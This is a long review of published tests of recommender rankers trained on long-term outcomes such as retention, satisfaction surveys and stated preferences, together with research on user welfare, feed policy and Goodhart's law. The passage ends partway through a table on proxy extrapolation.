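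For 37% of users, every version of the ranker chose the same show, so the group they were assigned to made no difference. Among the other 63%, the test group spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show and listened to it on 32% more days. Fewer of them tried the show, so the extra listening came from people who continued with it. The median also rose by more than 80%, so the result wasn't due to a few devoted fans.

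The 81% gain is in listening to one recommended show, not total time on Spotify. If the unaffected users listened to their shows about as much as the affected users in the control group did, the gain across all users was about 51%. Total podcast listening in the same test did not differ detectably between the groups, even with a sample of 2.56 million.

A second test made a larger and more lasting change. For nine weeks, Spotify kept a row of podcast suggestions near the top of the home screen and varied only how it ranked them. Tens of thousands of shows were eligible. In week eight, the test group spent 1.7% more minutes on podcasts of all kinds, an effect that took many weeks to develop. Over the first six weeks, listening to newly discovered shows rose by 6.2%. The number of people who made a lasting discovery, defined as a new show they played on at least three days and for at least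 two hours, rose by 5.4%.

This Spotify test is some of the best evidence for ranking by longer-term outcomes, because both rankers used similar predictions of a first listen and only the test ranker also accounted for later listening. But all three outcomes count only podcasts, and some of the extra podcast time may have replaced time spent on music. Spotify had also run live tests only on shows that were new to the listener, and its evidence on when to remind people of familiar shows came from old logs.

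The researchers reused the banner data to estimate how much less data their approach needs than a simple average of each person's total podcast minutes over the 60 days. Their approach multiplied the rate of first listens by the average time that earlier listeners went on to spend with the show. The simple average had a standard error more than 350 times as large, so it would need more than 120,000 times as much data to be as precise, since the data required grows with the square of the standard error.

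That figure comes from a calculation, not from training two recommenders and comparing them. Part of the saving also depends on assuming that the recommended podcast doesn't take time away from other shows. The narrower method ignores those shows, so it counts an extra hour of the recommended podcast as a gain even if the listener gave up an hour of another one.

### Adding later value to an existing score

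YouTube tested its new ranker against its old formula, a harder baseline to beat than a click model. The formula already combined predictions of clicks, watch time and other behaviour, with weights that an automated search had tuned. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a small neural network that uses those predictions to estimate long-term satisfaction. They don't say how long a period "long-term" covers.

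The network assumes that people read a page from the top, and that at each video they click, move on or leave the page. It ranks videos by

[chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving)] × lift

where lift is the expected later satisfaction after a click, minus the expected later satisfaction if the person leaves the page without clicking. The second quantity isn't zero, because someone who leaves may soon return through search or the home page.

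Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the person leave, and a lift of 1, which gives it a score of 0.50. Another has a 6% chance of a click, a 1% chance of making the person leave, and a lift of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.69. Showing the second video first is worth 0.06 × 0.8 + 0.93 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.141, compared with 0.138 for the opposite order. The first video has the higher click rate and the higher lift, but it makes too many people leave who might have clicked on the other one.

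The initial version, which left out the chance that a user leaves, beat the old formula by 0.21% on YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Adding that chance raised the measure by another 0.66% (95% confidence interval 0.60% to 0.72%). Both versions used the same long-term reward, so the larger gain came from a better model of how people read a page. The tests lasted roughly a week, and Wu and colleagues don't say how many people took part.

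Meta tried a similar addition to an advertising system that serves about two billion people a day. Its existing ranker scored each advertisement by the advertiser's bid times the expected chance of a conversion, such as a purchase or subscription. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, changed the score to

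(1 − α) × auction score + α × predicted conversions over about two weeks

They used SARSA to estimate the second term, the old ranker's Q-function, and then took one step of policy improvement. Although α was 0.96, predicted conversions contributed less than 8% of the final score because the two quantities were on very different scales.

Xu and colleagues proved that this blend cannot lower expected long-run conversions if the Q-values are exact. When the blend changes which advertisement wins, the new winner has a lower auction score than the old one, so it must have a higher Q-value.

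In a six-week test with 40 million people in each group, conversions rose by 4% to 10% while the number of advertisements shown stayed about the same. That is a large effect, but the old ranker wasn't designed to maximize conversions and also favoured high bids. Giving more weight to immediate conversions might have raised the total too, but no group in the test had a ranker that did this. Xu and colleagues report conversions but not revenue, so the cost of passing over higher bids is unknown.

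### Return visits and relationships at Kuaishou

Kuaishou is a Chinese short-video app with hundreds of millions of users. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained the app's ranker to shorten the time until a person's next visit. The app already had models that predicted eight responses, including watch time, likes and comments. Each time someone requested more videos, the new system chose eight weights for these predictions, which is much easier than choosing among millions of videos directly. The app then showed the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

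The discount factor was 0.95 per visit, which gives a horizon of about 20 visits, and nothing was discounted within a visit. The researchers divided each person's actual time away by their predicted time away, so that the ranker wasn't penalized when an occasional user stayed away for days as usual. They also trained separate policies for frequent and occasional users. The policies learned from immediate watch time and interactions as well as return visits.

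The baseline used an automated search to find good weights, a common method in the industry. After 100 days, people in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often, and there were 0.2% more daily users. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. Retention rose slowly for the first 80 days and sharply for the last 20. Cai and colleagues attribute the gains to continued training but don't explain the acceleration, so something else may have changed around day 80.

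*AURO* (2023) used this learner as the baseline for a method designed to adapt as people's behaviour shifts. It tested the method for two weeks on a short-video platform, with about 25 million daily active users divided among several groups. The results were weak even for such a large test. The new method raised the seven-day return rate by 0.014% (±0.009%) and time in the app by 0.026% (±0.018%).

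The same test included TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both TD3 and the baseline were trained on a later outcome. TD3 changed the return rate by 0.004%, plus or minus 0.015%, so it had no detectable advantage over the baseline. It raised the click-through rate by 0.14% but lowered time in the app by 0.07%.

More recent work at Kuaishou resembles Spotify's, but with authors in place of podcasts. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimated the value of a person's later encounters with the same author, counting clicks, longer views, follows and the virtual gifts that viewers buy for live-streamers. Encounters can be so far apart that Kuaishou's shortened logs contained a consecutive pair only 47% of the time, so a separate model predicted the state of the relationship at the next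 encounter.

They tested the system on live streams on Kwai, another of the company's apps, from July to October 2024. The test group contained 20% of users, or more than 20 million people. Revenue rose by 38.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. The number of people who sent gifts in a week rose by only 5.4%. If gifts supply most of the revenue, each giver spent about 32% more on average. The interval's exact limits may be unreliable, because the method Li and colleagues describe should produce symmetrical intervals and several of theirs are lopsided.

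On Kuaishou's short-video feed, a ranker trained on later outcomes raised watch time by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021% in a November and December test with another 20% of users. In the researchers' offline simulator, the same method had produced more than six times as much watch time per session as an ordinary ranker. This gap is a good reason to discount results from simulated users.

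### Same reward, longer horizon

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to changing only the horizon. The researchers, who work at Pinterest, tested their method on 40 million users of a video platform. The baseline ranked videos by the predicted chance that the user would save each one. The new ranker used the same signal but added up predicted saves over the rest of the session, with a discount factor of 0.75, which gives a horizon of about four videos.

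They trained it on simulated sessions, in which the existing supervised model predicted how a person would respond to each video. The new network started with that model's weights, so it could already predict an immediate save. It then learned how one video would affect the responses to the next few.

In the live test, people watched 8.9% more videos and saved 3.7% more. Videos watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.8%, and sessions with at least ten interactions rose by 4.7%. Saves rose less than videos watched, so saves per video fell by about 5%, and more of the ranker's reward came from keeping sessions going.

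This result supports planning a few videos ahead. But a ranker that uses saves alone may give low ranks to videos that people enjoy but don't save, so the 15.8% gain might be smaller when compared with a ranker that uses a mixed score. Ben Ayed and colleagues don't state how long the test lasted or whether people returned more often.

### The tests side by side

| Test | Baseline | Reward and horizon | Size and length | Main result |
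|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify banner | Chance of a first listen | Days spent with a show, over 60 days | 12 markets, one week plus follow-up to 60 days | +81% minutes on the show among affected users |
| Spotify row of shows | Chance of a first listen | Days spent with a show, over 60 days | Users not stated, nine weeks | +1.7% podcast minutes in week eight |
| YouTube | Tuned mix of predictions | Satisfaction with videos, horizon not stated | Users not stated, on the order of a week | +0.21%, then a further +0.66%, in long-term satisfaction |
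| Meta advertisements | Bid × chance of a conversion | Conversions over about two weeks | 40 million per group, six weeks | +4% to +10% conversions |
| Kuaishou return visits | Tuned weights on eight predictions | Time between visits, about 20 visits ahead, plus immediate engagement | Users not stated, more than 100 days | +0.2% daily users, +0.063% seven-day retention |
| *AURO* | Kuaishou's return-visit learner | Return visits, horizon not stated | 25 million daily users across all groups, two weeks | +0.014% seven-day return rate |
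| Kwai live streams | Existing ranker | Later encounters with an author | More than 20 million in the test group, July to October | +38.6% revenue |
| Kuaishou short videos | Existing ranker | Later encounters with an author | 20% of users, November to December | +0.131% watch time, +0.021% weekly retention |
| Ben Ayed and colleagues | Chance of a save | Saves over about four videos | 40 million users, length not stated | +3.7% saves, +15.8% longer watches |

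### How much comes from looking further ahead?

None of the baselines is a pure click model. The closest is Spotify's, which predicts whether someone will start a show. YouTube and Kuaishou compared their new rankers with tuned mixtures of many predictions, and those tests are a better guide to what a large platform could still gain. A well-chosen mixture may already capture some long-term value, for example by giving a save more weight than a click.

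A rise in retention doesn't prove that a ranker optimized for later outcomes. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a test on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, of a generative recommender that writes suggested search queries instead of scoring a fixed list. The recommender was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based on clicks. Over 30 days, orders credited to the suggestions rose by 10.3% and seven-day retention by 3.7%. Better suggestions could explain both increases, even if the recommender optimized for nothing beyond the next click.

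*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes training a short-video ranker to agree with people's answers to satisfaction questions. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, retention, watch time and reported satisfaction all improved. The answers may simply be a better reward because they carry more information about a video than a like or a completed view does.

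Cai and colleagues separated some of these effects in a simulator. Next-day retention was 58.7% with the automated search for weights, 59.6% with a learner that counted only the time until the next visit, and 60.1% when the learner also counted later visits. Their other techniques, such as also rewarding immediate engagement, raised it to 61.8%. Extending the horizon beyond the next visit therefore accounted for only about a sixth of the total gain. The users were simulated, and even the next visit is a later outcome than a click, but the result suggests that much of the benefit may come simply from rewarding return visits.

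### One page or the whole app?

A ranker can improve results on its own page by taking activity from other pages. When YouTube set the value of leaving a page to zero, satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team measuring only the watch page would have launched the worse version.

The Spotify results are also smaller on broader measures, falling from 81% for a single recommended show to 6.2% for newly discovered podcasts and 1.7% for all podcasts. The 81% figure comes from a different test, so the three figures don't measure the same effect at different scales. Still, a small change to one part of an app is very unlikely to change a person's total use by 81%.

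For comparison, *KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a conventional upgrade to the models that gather candidate videos at Kuaishou. In a week-long test on 10% of users, the upgrade raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41% in three parts of the service, making it one of the company's most successful retrieval experiments that year. The author-relationship ranker's gain of 0.131% is at the bottom of that range, so training on later outcomes raised watch time about as much as a good conventional improvement.

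The benefit may also grow after a short test ends. Sigerson and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment in which a more varied home page increased daily viewers, and the increase was still growing after four months. On Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements were sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months. But neither experiment tested a ranker that plans ahead.

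### What companies choose to publish

Companies ran all these tests on their own systems, and outsiders can't repeat them. They also chose the measures, some of which are close to what they trained the ranker to produce. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month Pinterest test with about 12 million people in each group. A model trained to predict whether people would return to saved pins raised clicks on those pins by 0.95% to 1.42%. This confirms that the model worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence that people became more loyal to Pinterest.

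*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, which reports Pinterest's gains from deeper sessions, describes the changes in all the metrics it shows as statistically significant. Readers can't tell whether the researchers showed every metric they measured or left out those without significant changes.

Publishing only significant gains exaggerates their size. Suppose a new ranker raises retention by 0.01%, and the standard error of the test is also 0.01%. About 17% of such tests would find a significant gain, and the average gain measured in those tests would be 0.025%, two and a half times the true effect. This matters less for YouTube's 0.66%, which has a narrow confidence interval, than for the revenue figure from Kwai.

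Most published null and negative results are for alternatives to the method a paper recommends, such as TD3 or a version of YouTube's ranker that predicted the two parts of lift separately and did 0.12% worse. Some methods never reach a live test. *AURO* tested fewer methods on real users than in simulation because a poor one might bore or annoy people. Netflix's offline gains often disappear in A/B tests, so other companies probably have many unpublished failures too.

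Spotify, YouTube and Kuaishou all put their new rankers into regular use. This is further evidence that the rankers helped, because a company has little to gain from misjudging its own retention. But a company only needs to expect some benefit to launch a ranker, and that benefit could be much smaller than the published figure.

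## Does pursuing retention or satisfaction make users better off?

The live tests counted visits, minutes, saves and purchases, which are all things that users do. Someone may open an app 40 times a day, wish they opened it less, and be better or worse off because of it. These are separate facts, and a platform learns them in different ways:

| Possible target | Example | How a platform can learn it |
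|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Opens the app 40 times a day | Logs |
| Stated preference | Would rather open it five times | Surveys and settings |
| Welfare | Sleeps less, or has more friends, because of the app | Only indirectly, for example from well-being questionnaires |

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that recommender research often treats these as interchangeable. In Lerman's account, a ranker can predict behaviour accurately, as its engineers intended, and still fail its users. One reason is that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so a ranker trained on behaviour learns mostly about the quick reactions.

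### When longer sessions are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. If a guest eats a whole bowl of potato chips, the host might assume the guest loves chips and decide to refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. The paper's model assumes that the platform only wants to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

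Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model counts the reflective side's interests as the user's real ones. The user sees one item after another. Four numbers matter:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants another.
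- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user carries on without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, the user wants 1/(1 − q) items, then sees another p/(1 − p) before getting a chance to leave. So

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of the net value is the gain from the items the user wanted, and the second is the time lost afterwards. If the total would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app at all. Here are some invented feeds with v = 1.6 and W = 1:

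| Feed | p | Items wanted | Items seen | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 5 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |

An A/B test that measures session length can't distinguish the very moreish feed from the one that stays interesting for longer, because both produce sessions of eight items. If a platform can change only how moreish the feed is, the version with the longest sessions always gives the user zero net value and is on the verge of driving them away.

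Moreish items can also be better items. If v rises by 0.125 for every 0.1 increase in p, the net value peaks at 5.25, when p is 0.6 and the user sees 6.5 items. As p rises further, sessions get longer and the net value falls, reaching zero at about 13.6 items. More engagement therefore makes the user better off only up to 6.5 items.

Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question, but it is worth less per minute.

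A platform could look for the problem by surveying people after their sessions. In the model, longer sessions are worth less than shorter ones if p is larger than q and an item is worth less than twice the time it takes. Longer sessions are worth more if p is smaller than q and an item is worth more than twice the time it takes. In the remaining cases, whether a longer session is worth more can depend on how long the session is.

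### Would a dissatisfied user leave?

The impulsive side can prolong a session in this model, but only the reflective side can start one. Visits are therefore a better guide to value than minutes. Suppose that people's alternatives differ, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and that the feed is otherwise the original one:

| p | Items per session | Share of people who visit | Items per person, including non-visitors |
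|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 83% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 50% | 4 |

As the feed becomes harder to stop scrolling, people with better things to do stop coming, while those who remain stay longer. A team that measured only sessions would record a 60% gain and miss the loss of half its users, which measuring retention would reveal. The main argument for targeting retention is that people eventually leave a service that isn't worth their time. Ted Sanders made a similar argument about Netflix subscriptions.

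The argument assumes that people can foresee how a visit will go and act on what they foresee. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, found that neither is fully true. Their 2020 experiment, with roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, tested two interventions. One gave people a temporary incentive to use social media less. They kept using it less after the incentive ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The other let people set limits on their own future screen time. People with perfect self-control would not need such limits, but participants' use fell substantially.

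People in the experiment also paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The evidence for habits and self-control problems is fairly strong because it comes from randomized interventions. The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use is less certain, because it depends on a model of what people would do with perfect self-control, which nobody observed. It also implies that most use has some other cause. But if the estimate is roughly right, a ranker that increases use is likely to increase failures of self-control too.

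Retention has the same weakness, since both the guitar course and a habit of scrolling in bed bring people back every day. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model and assume that a user's reflective side correctly forecasts the value of a visit. They also note that when one platform's posts are embedded in another, people can start watching before they have decided to.

People may also return because they are afraid of missing out. If a student's classmates arrange everything on one app, leaving it means missing the arrangements. In the model, W falls as more classmates join, because the alternative to using the app gets worse. Every student may then return daily even if all of them would prefer that nobody used it. Retention would be high because being the only one absent is worse than using the app.

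Competition lets dissatisfied users switch to another recommender. In a toy simulation designed to study retention as a reward, recommenders that maximized engagement usually produced worse outcomes than ones aligned with users' interests. Competition between recommenders generally left the simulated society better off than either engagement maximizers or no recommendations. Competition is probably less effective when people's friends are all on one platform, because switching to a better ranker would mean leaving those friends behind.

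### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Asking people what they want avoids some of these problems. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's ranker chose with the stated preferences of 806 American users. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each person. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

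Users preferred the ranker's choices to the latest tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, but the ranker had a much larger effect on how much people used Twitter. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

Among political tweets, people preferred the chronological ones to those the ranker selected, which scored 0.18 standard deviations lower and whose authors were considerably angrier. Across all tweets, the ranker also selected more that were partisan or hostile to the reader's political opponents, and its selections made readers feel worse about those opponents. They also made people slightly happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the ranker amplified emotion in general.

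Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranker's feed. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

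When people had time to think, they still preferred their own political side, which complicates the idea that divisive feeds result from quick reactions overriding people's better judgement. For groups defined by race or religion, however, earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced the bias towards people's own group.

The third feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranker had selected half of them. People might have welcomed more polite tweets from the other side if they had been available. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without giving people more content from their own side, but it added a goal that users hadn't stated.

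The survey covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The third feed also used people's real answers about each tweet, while a ranker in actual use would have to predict them.

### What people would ideally read

Stated preferences can depend on which kind of preference a survey asks about. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read the article in each of 52 news posts, and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained one set of models on each kind of answer. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the posts, and the models used those reactions to recommend one of the other ten.

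Participants were randomly assigned to receive the article one model predicted they would "actually" most want, the article another model predicted they would "ideally" most want, or a random article. The main comparison covers only the 2,504 participants for whom the two models recommended different articles. The "actual" model was more likely to pick a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" model was more likely to pick personal finance tips.

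| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants were also willing to pay 19% more per month for the service that used ideal preferences. Everyone read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so these ratings don't come only from people who liked the look of it. Ten of the study's eleven preregistered predictions were correct.

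This is good evidence that ranking by ideal preferences can leave people feeling better off even when it loses clicks, but weaker evidence that they were better off. Enjoyment is part of welfare, and it fell by half a point. Someone who reads about pensions may report feeling better off because they think they ought to, and the experiment didn't check whether anyone's finances later improved. Participants said they would be slightly more likely to return, but there was no real service to return to. People who read only worthy articles for a month might get bored and leave, as Rohin Shah suggested.

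A longer test on a real feed could check this. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a collaboration in which outside researchers and Meta employees adjust Facebook's ranking for volunteers in response to their feedback over several months.

### The cost of asking

Users would not tolerate a question about every item, so platforms survey a small random sample and train a model to predict the missing answers. The review by Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. These surveys have three main problems.

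Most people ignore satisfaction surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 regular users and 1,000 occasional ones. Among regular users, 10% answer and 80% of the answers are positive. Among occasional users, 2% answer and 40% of the answers are positive. The platform receives 88 positive answers out of 120, or 73%, although the average across the two groups is 60%. Giving each occasional user's answer five times the weight corrects this. But if, within each group, annoyed people are less likely to answer, the weighted figure is still too high. The platform also can't survey people who have already left.

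The wording of a survey question also changes the results. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether people like a post and asking whether it is "good for the world". Asking whether a post is "worth your time" sets such a low bar that most answers are a four or five out of five. A platform can therefore influence its measure of satisfaction by choosing the question. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

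The predictions are also poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers. They can still be useful to a ranker that chooses from thousands of items. With a correlation of 0.2, items predicted to be two standard deviations above average get answers that average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. But for any single item, the prediction is a weak guide to whether a particular person will be satisfied.

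Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a working system that uses survey answers to rank videos. Facebook asks a random sample of people how well a video they just saw matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It simplifies each answer to a yes or no, weights the answers to correct for differences in who responds, and trains a small model to predict them from the main ranker's existing predictions. The ranker then modestly boosts videos with high predicted scores and demotes those with low ones.

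Only 48.3% of the videos that Facebook's earlier rules labelled as matching a person's interests were correct matches. The figure for the new model is 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches are still wrong. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

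In this test, satisfaction and engagement improved together, so companies don't always have to choose between them. The result adds to the public evidence that survey-based ranking can improve retention. Cunningham and colleagues had found that evidence lacking in 2024. But a video that matches someone's interests can still keep them up too late.

*Retentive Relevance*, by another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), surveyed people in 18 countries about how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers predicted next-day return better than engagement did, and better than answers to questions about whether a video matched people's interests or was worth their time. In a 14-day A/B test, ranking with a model that predicted the answers improved retention, engagement and content quality.

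The wording makes this survey a good surrogate for retention but a poor measure of welfare. A person who can't stop watching gambling videos could truthfully answer "very likely". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reported gains from a similar approach and treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of "true satisfaction". That is a strong assumption because answers depend heavily on the question and on who responds.

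### Quality ratings and well-being

A platform can also rank items by someone other than the user judging their quality. A quality rating is a score given to an item regardless of who is viewing it. It may come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings or a simple rule. Google uses raters to label search results, and YouTube predicts which videos are sensationalist.

Many workshop participants had found that higher-quality content tended to get less engagement, especially for political and health content. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

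According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking by predicted engagement clearly produces higher retention than a chronological feed, and adding quality ratings often raises retention further. The long Facebook and YouTube tests described earlier support this. Retention may therefore conflict with quality less than clicks do. Raters can still be wrong about what is good for a particular person, and a company decides what they look for.

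Effects on broader welfare are much harder to find. Ranking changes have typically moved measures of well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In a Facebook survey of 100,000 people, the company's 2018 ranking change had no detectable effect on well-being after six months. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but didn't change general well-being.

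By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 survey answers in each group, and detecting 0.01 takes 160,000. If 2% of people answer, a platform would have to survey eight million people in each group to detect the smaller effect. The largest platforms could do that occasionally, but no ranker could use the results to decide which post to show next. An average can also hide larger effects on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos.

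These results rule out large average effects on individuals over a few months, but not slower effects or effects on society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, who stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly change, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. People in an experiment also interact with people outside it. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that their friends found through a ranked one, which makes the two groups more alike.

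The rest of Lerman's case for functional misalignment relies on effects of this kind. A ranker trained on people's clicks changes what they see and click next, so small early differences can grow. In the MusicLab experiment, a site ranked unknown songs by downloads. A few songs became dominant, different songs succeeded in identical copies of the site, and quality was a poor predictor of success. These results support the claim about feedback. Lerman goes further, proposing that rankers help explain both polarization and the decline in young people's mental health. This is a hypothesis about whole societies, and Lerman acknowledges that the effect of social media on mental health is still debated.

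### Who chooses the outcome?

Each company currently chooses its own target. In 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, proposed that platforms offer at least one feed designed for long-term user value, meaning what people want on reflection, and make it the default for minors. It also wanted them to run long holdout experiments and publish the results. The proposal doesn't specify how to measure long-term value, so a company could choose a survey question that suited it. Published holdout results would make such a choice easier to criticize.

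In September 2026, Australia's government announced a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. The plan, which was then open for consultation, could give Australians a chronological feed of posts from the people and pages they follow by default.

Meta and other companies reply that people say they prefer such feeds but always engage with them less. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that without ranking, the app would be less engaging and less interesting, and creators would find it harder to reach an audience (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

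The companies are right that their ranking increases engagement. When researchers gave people roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But spending less time there harms users only if they valued the lost time, and the estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use suggests that they didn't value all of it.

A better argument for the companies is that chronological feeds can contain worse material. In the same experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal rankers used quality signals that the chronological feeds lacked. Australia could avoid some of this increase by allowing quality filters in the default feed, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as quality.

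The default matters more than whether users have a choice. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If feeds work the same way, a law that requires a chronological option but leaves the ranked feed as the default would change very little, while making the chronological feed the default could change what about a third of users see.

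## Why do proxy targets fail when they are optimised hard?

Netflix's engineers often found that an improved model scored higher on the proxy reward offline but did no better in the live test. One likely reason is that a stronger ranker searches more widely and picks items with more extreme scores, for which the proxy may be least reliable. Charles Goodhart's original remark, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control.

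*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes of proxy failure: selecting on noise, leaving the range where the proxy worked, acting on something correlated with the goal that doesn't cause it, and gaming by other people. All four can affect one ranker at once, but they need different remedies.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose a ranker scores each item by its true value to the user plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the ranker picks the highest-scoring item out of 10, the score averages 2.18 and the true value 1.09. If it picks from 1,000, the score averages 4.58 and the true value 2.29. On average, half of a high score is error, so the gap between the score and the true value roughly doubles. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is disappointing but not harmful, because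 searching more items still finds better ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayesian statistics to pull each score towards the average. The adjustment helps when some scores are noisier than others, but leaves the order unchanged when all are equally noisy. Suppose a typical post gets likes on 10% of showings, a new post has 3 likes from 4 showings, and an older one has 800 from 4,000. The raw rates for the new and older posts are 75% and 20%. If engineers add 100 imaginary showings with 10 likes to each record, the rates become 12.5% and 19.8%, and the older post ranks first.

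A proxy is more dangerous to optimise when its errors are rare but enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the highest proxy scores.

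Here is an invented example of rare, large errors. Item quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the score is exactly right for 999 of every 1,000 items. The remaining item has a huge score unrelated to its quality, perhaps because bots watched it or people left it playing overnight.

| Candidates searched | Chance that an inflated item wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.05 |
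| 100 | 10% | 9.43 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.83 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 |

Searching 100 items is better than searching 10, but searching 10,000 is no better than picking at random, even though the score is right 99.9% of the time.

### Leaving the range where the proxy worked

A ranker learns how a proxy relates to the goal from ordinary behaviour, then pushes people towards behaviour that the data didn't include. Suppose satisfaction with a session of t minutes is t − t²/120, and that nearly all past sessions lasted 30 minutes or less. A straight line of 0.8 points per minute fits those sessions well:

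| Minutes | Satisfaction predicted by the line | Actual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 16 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 24 | 22.5 |
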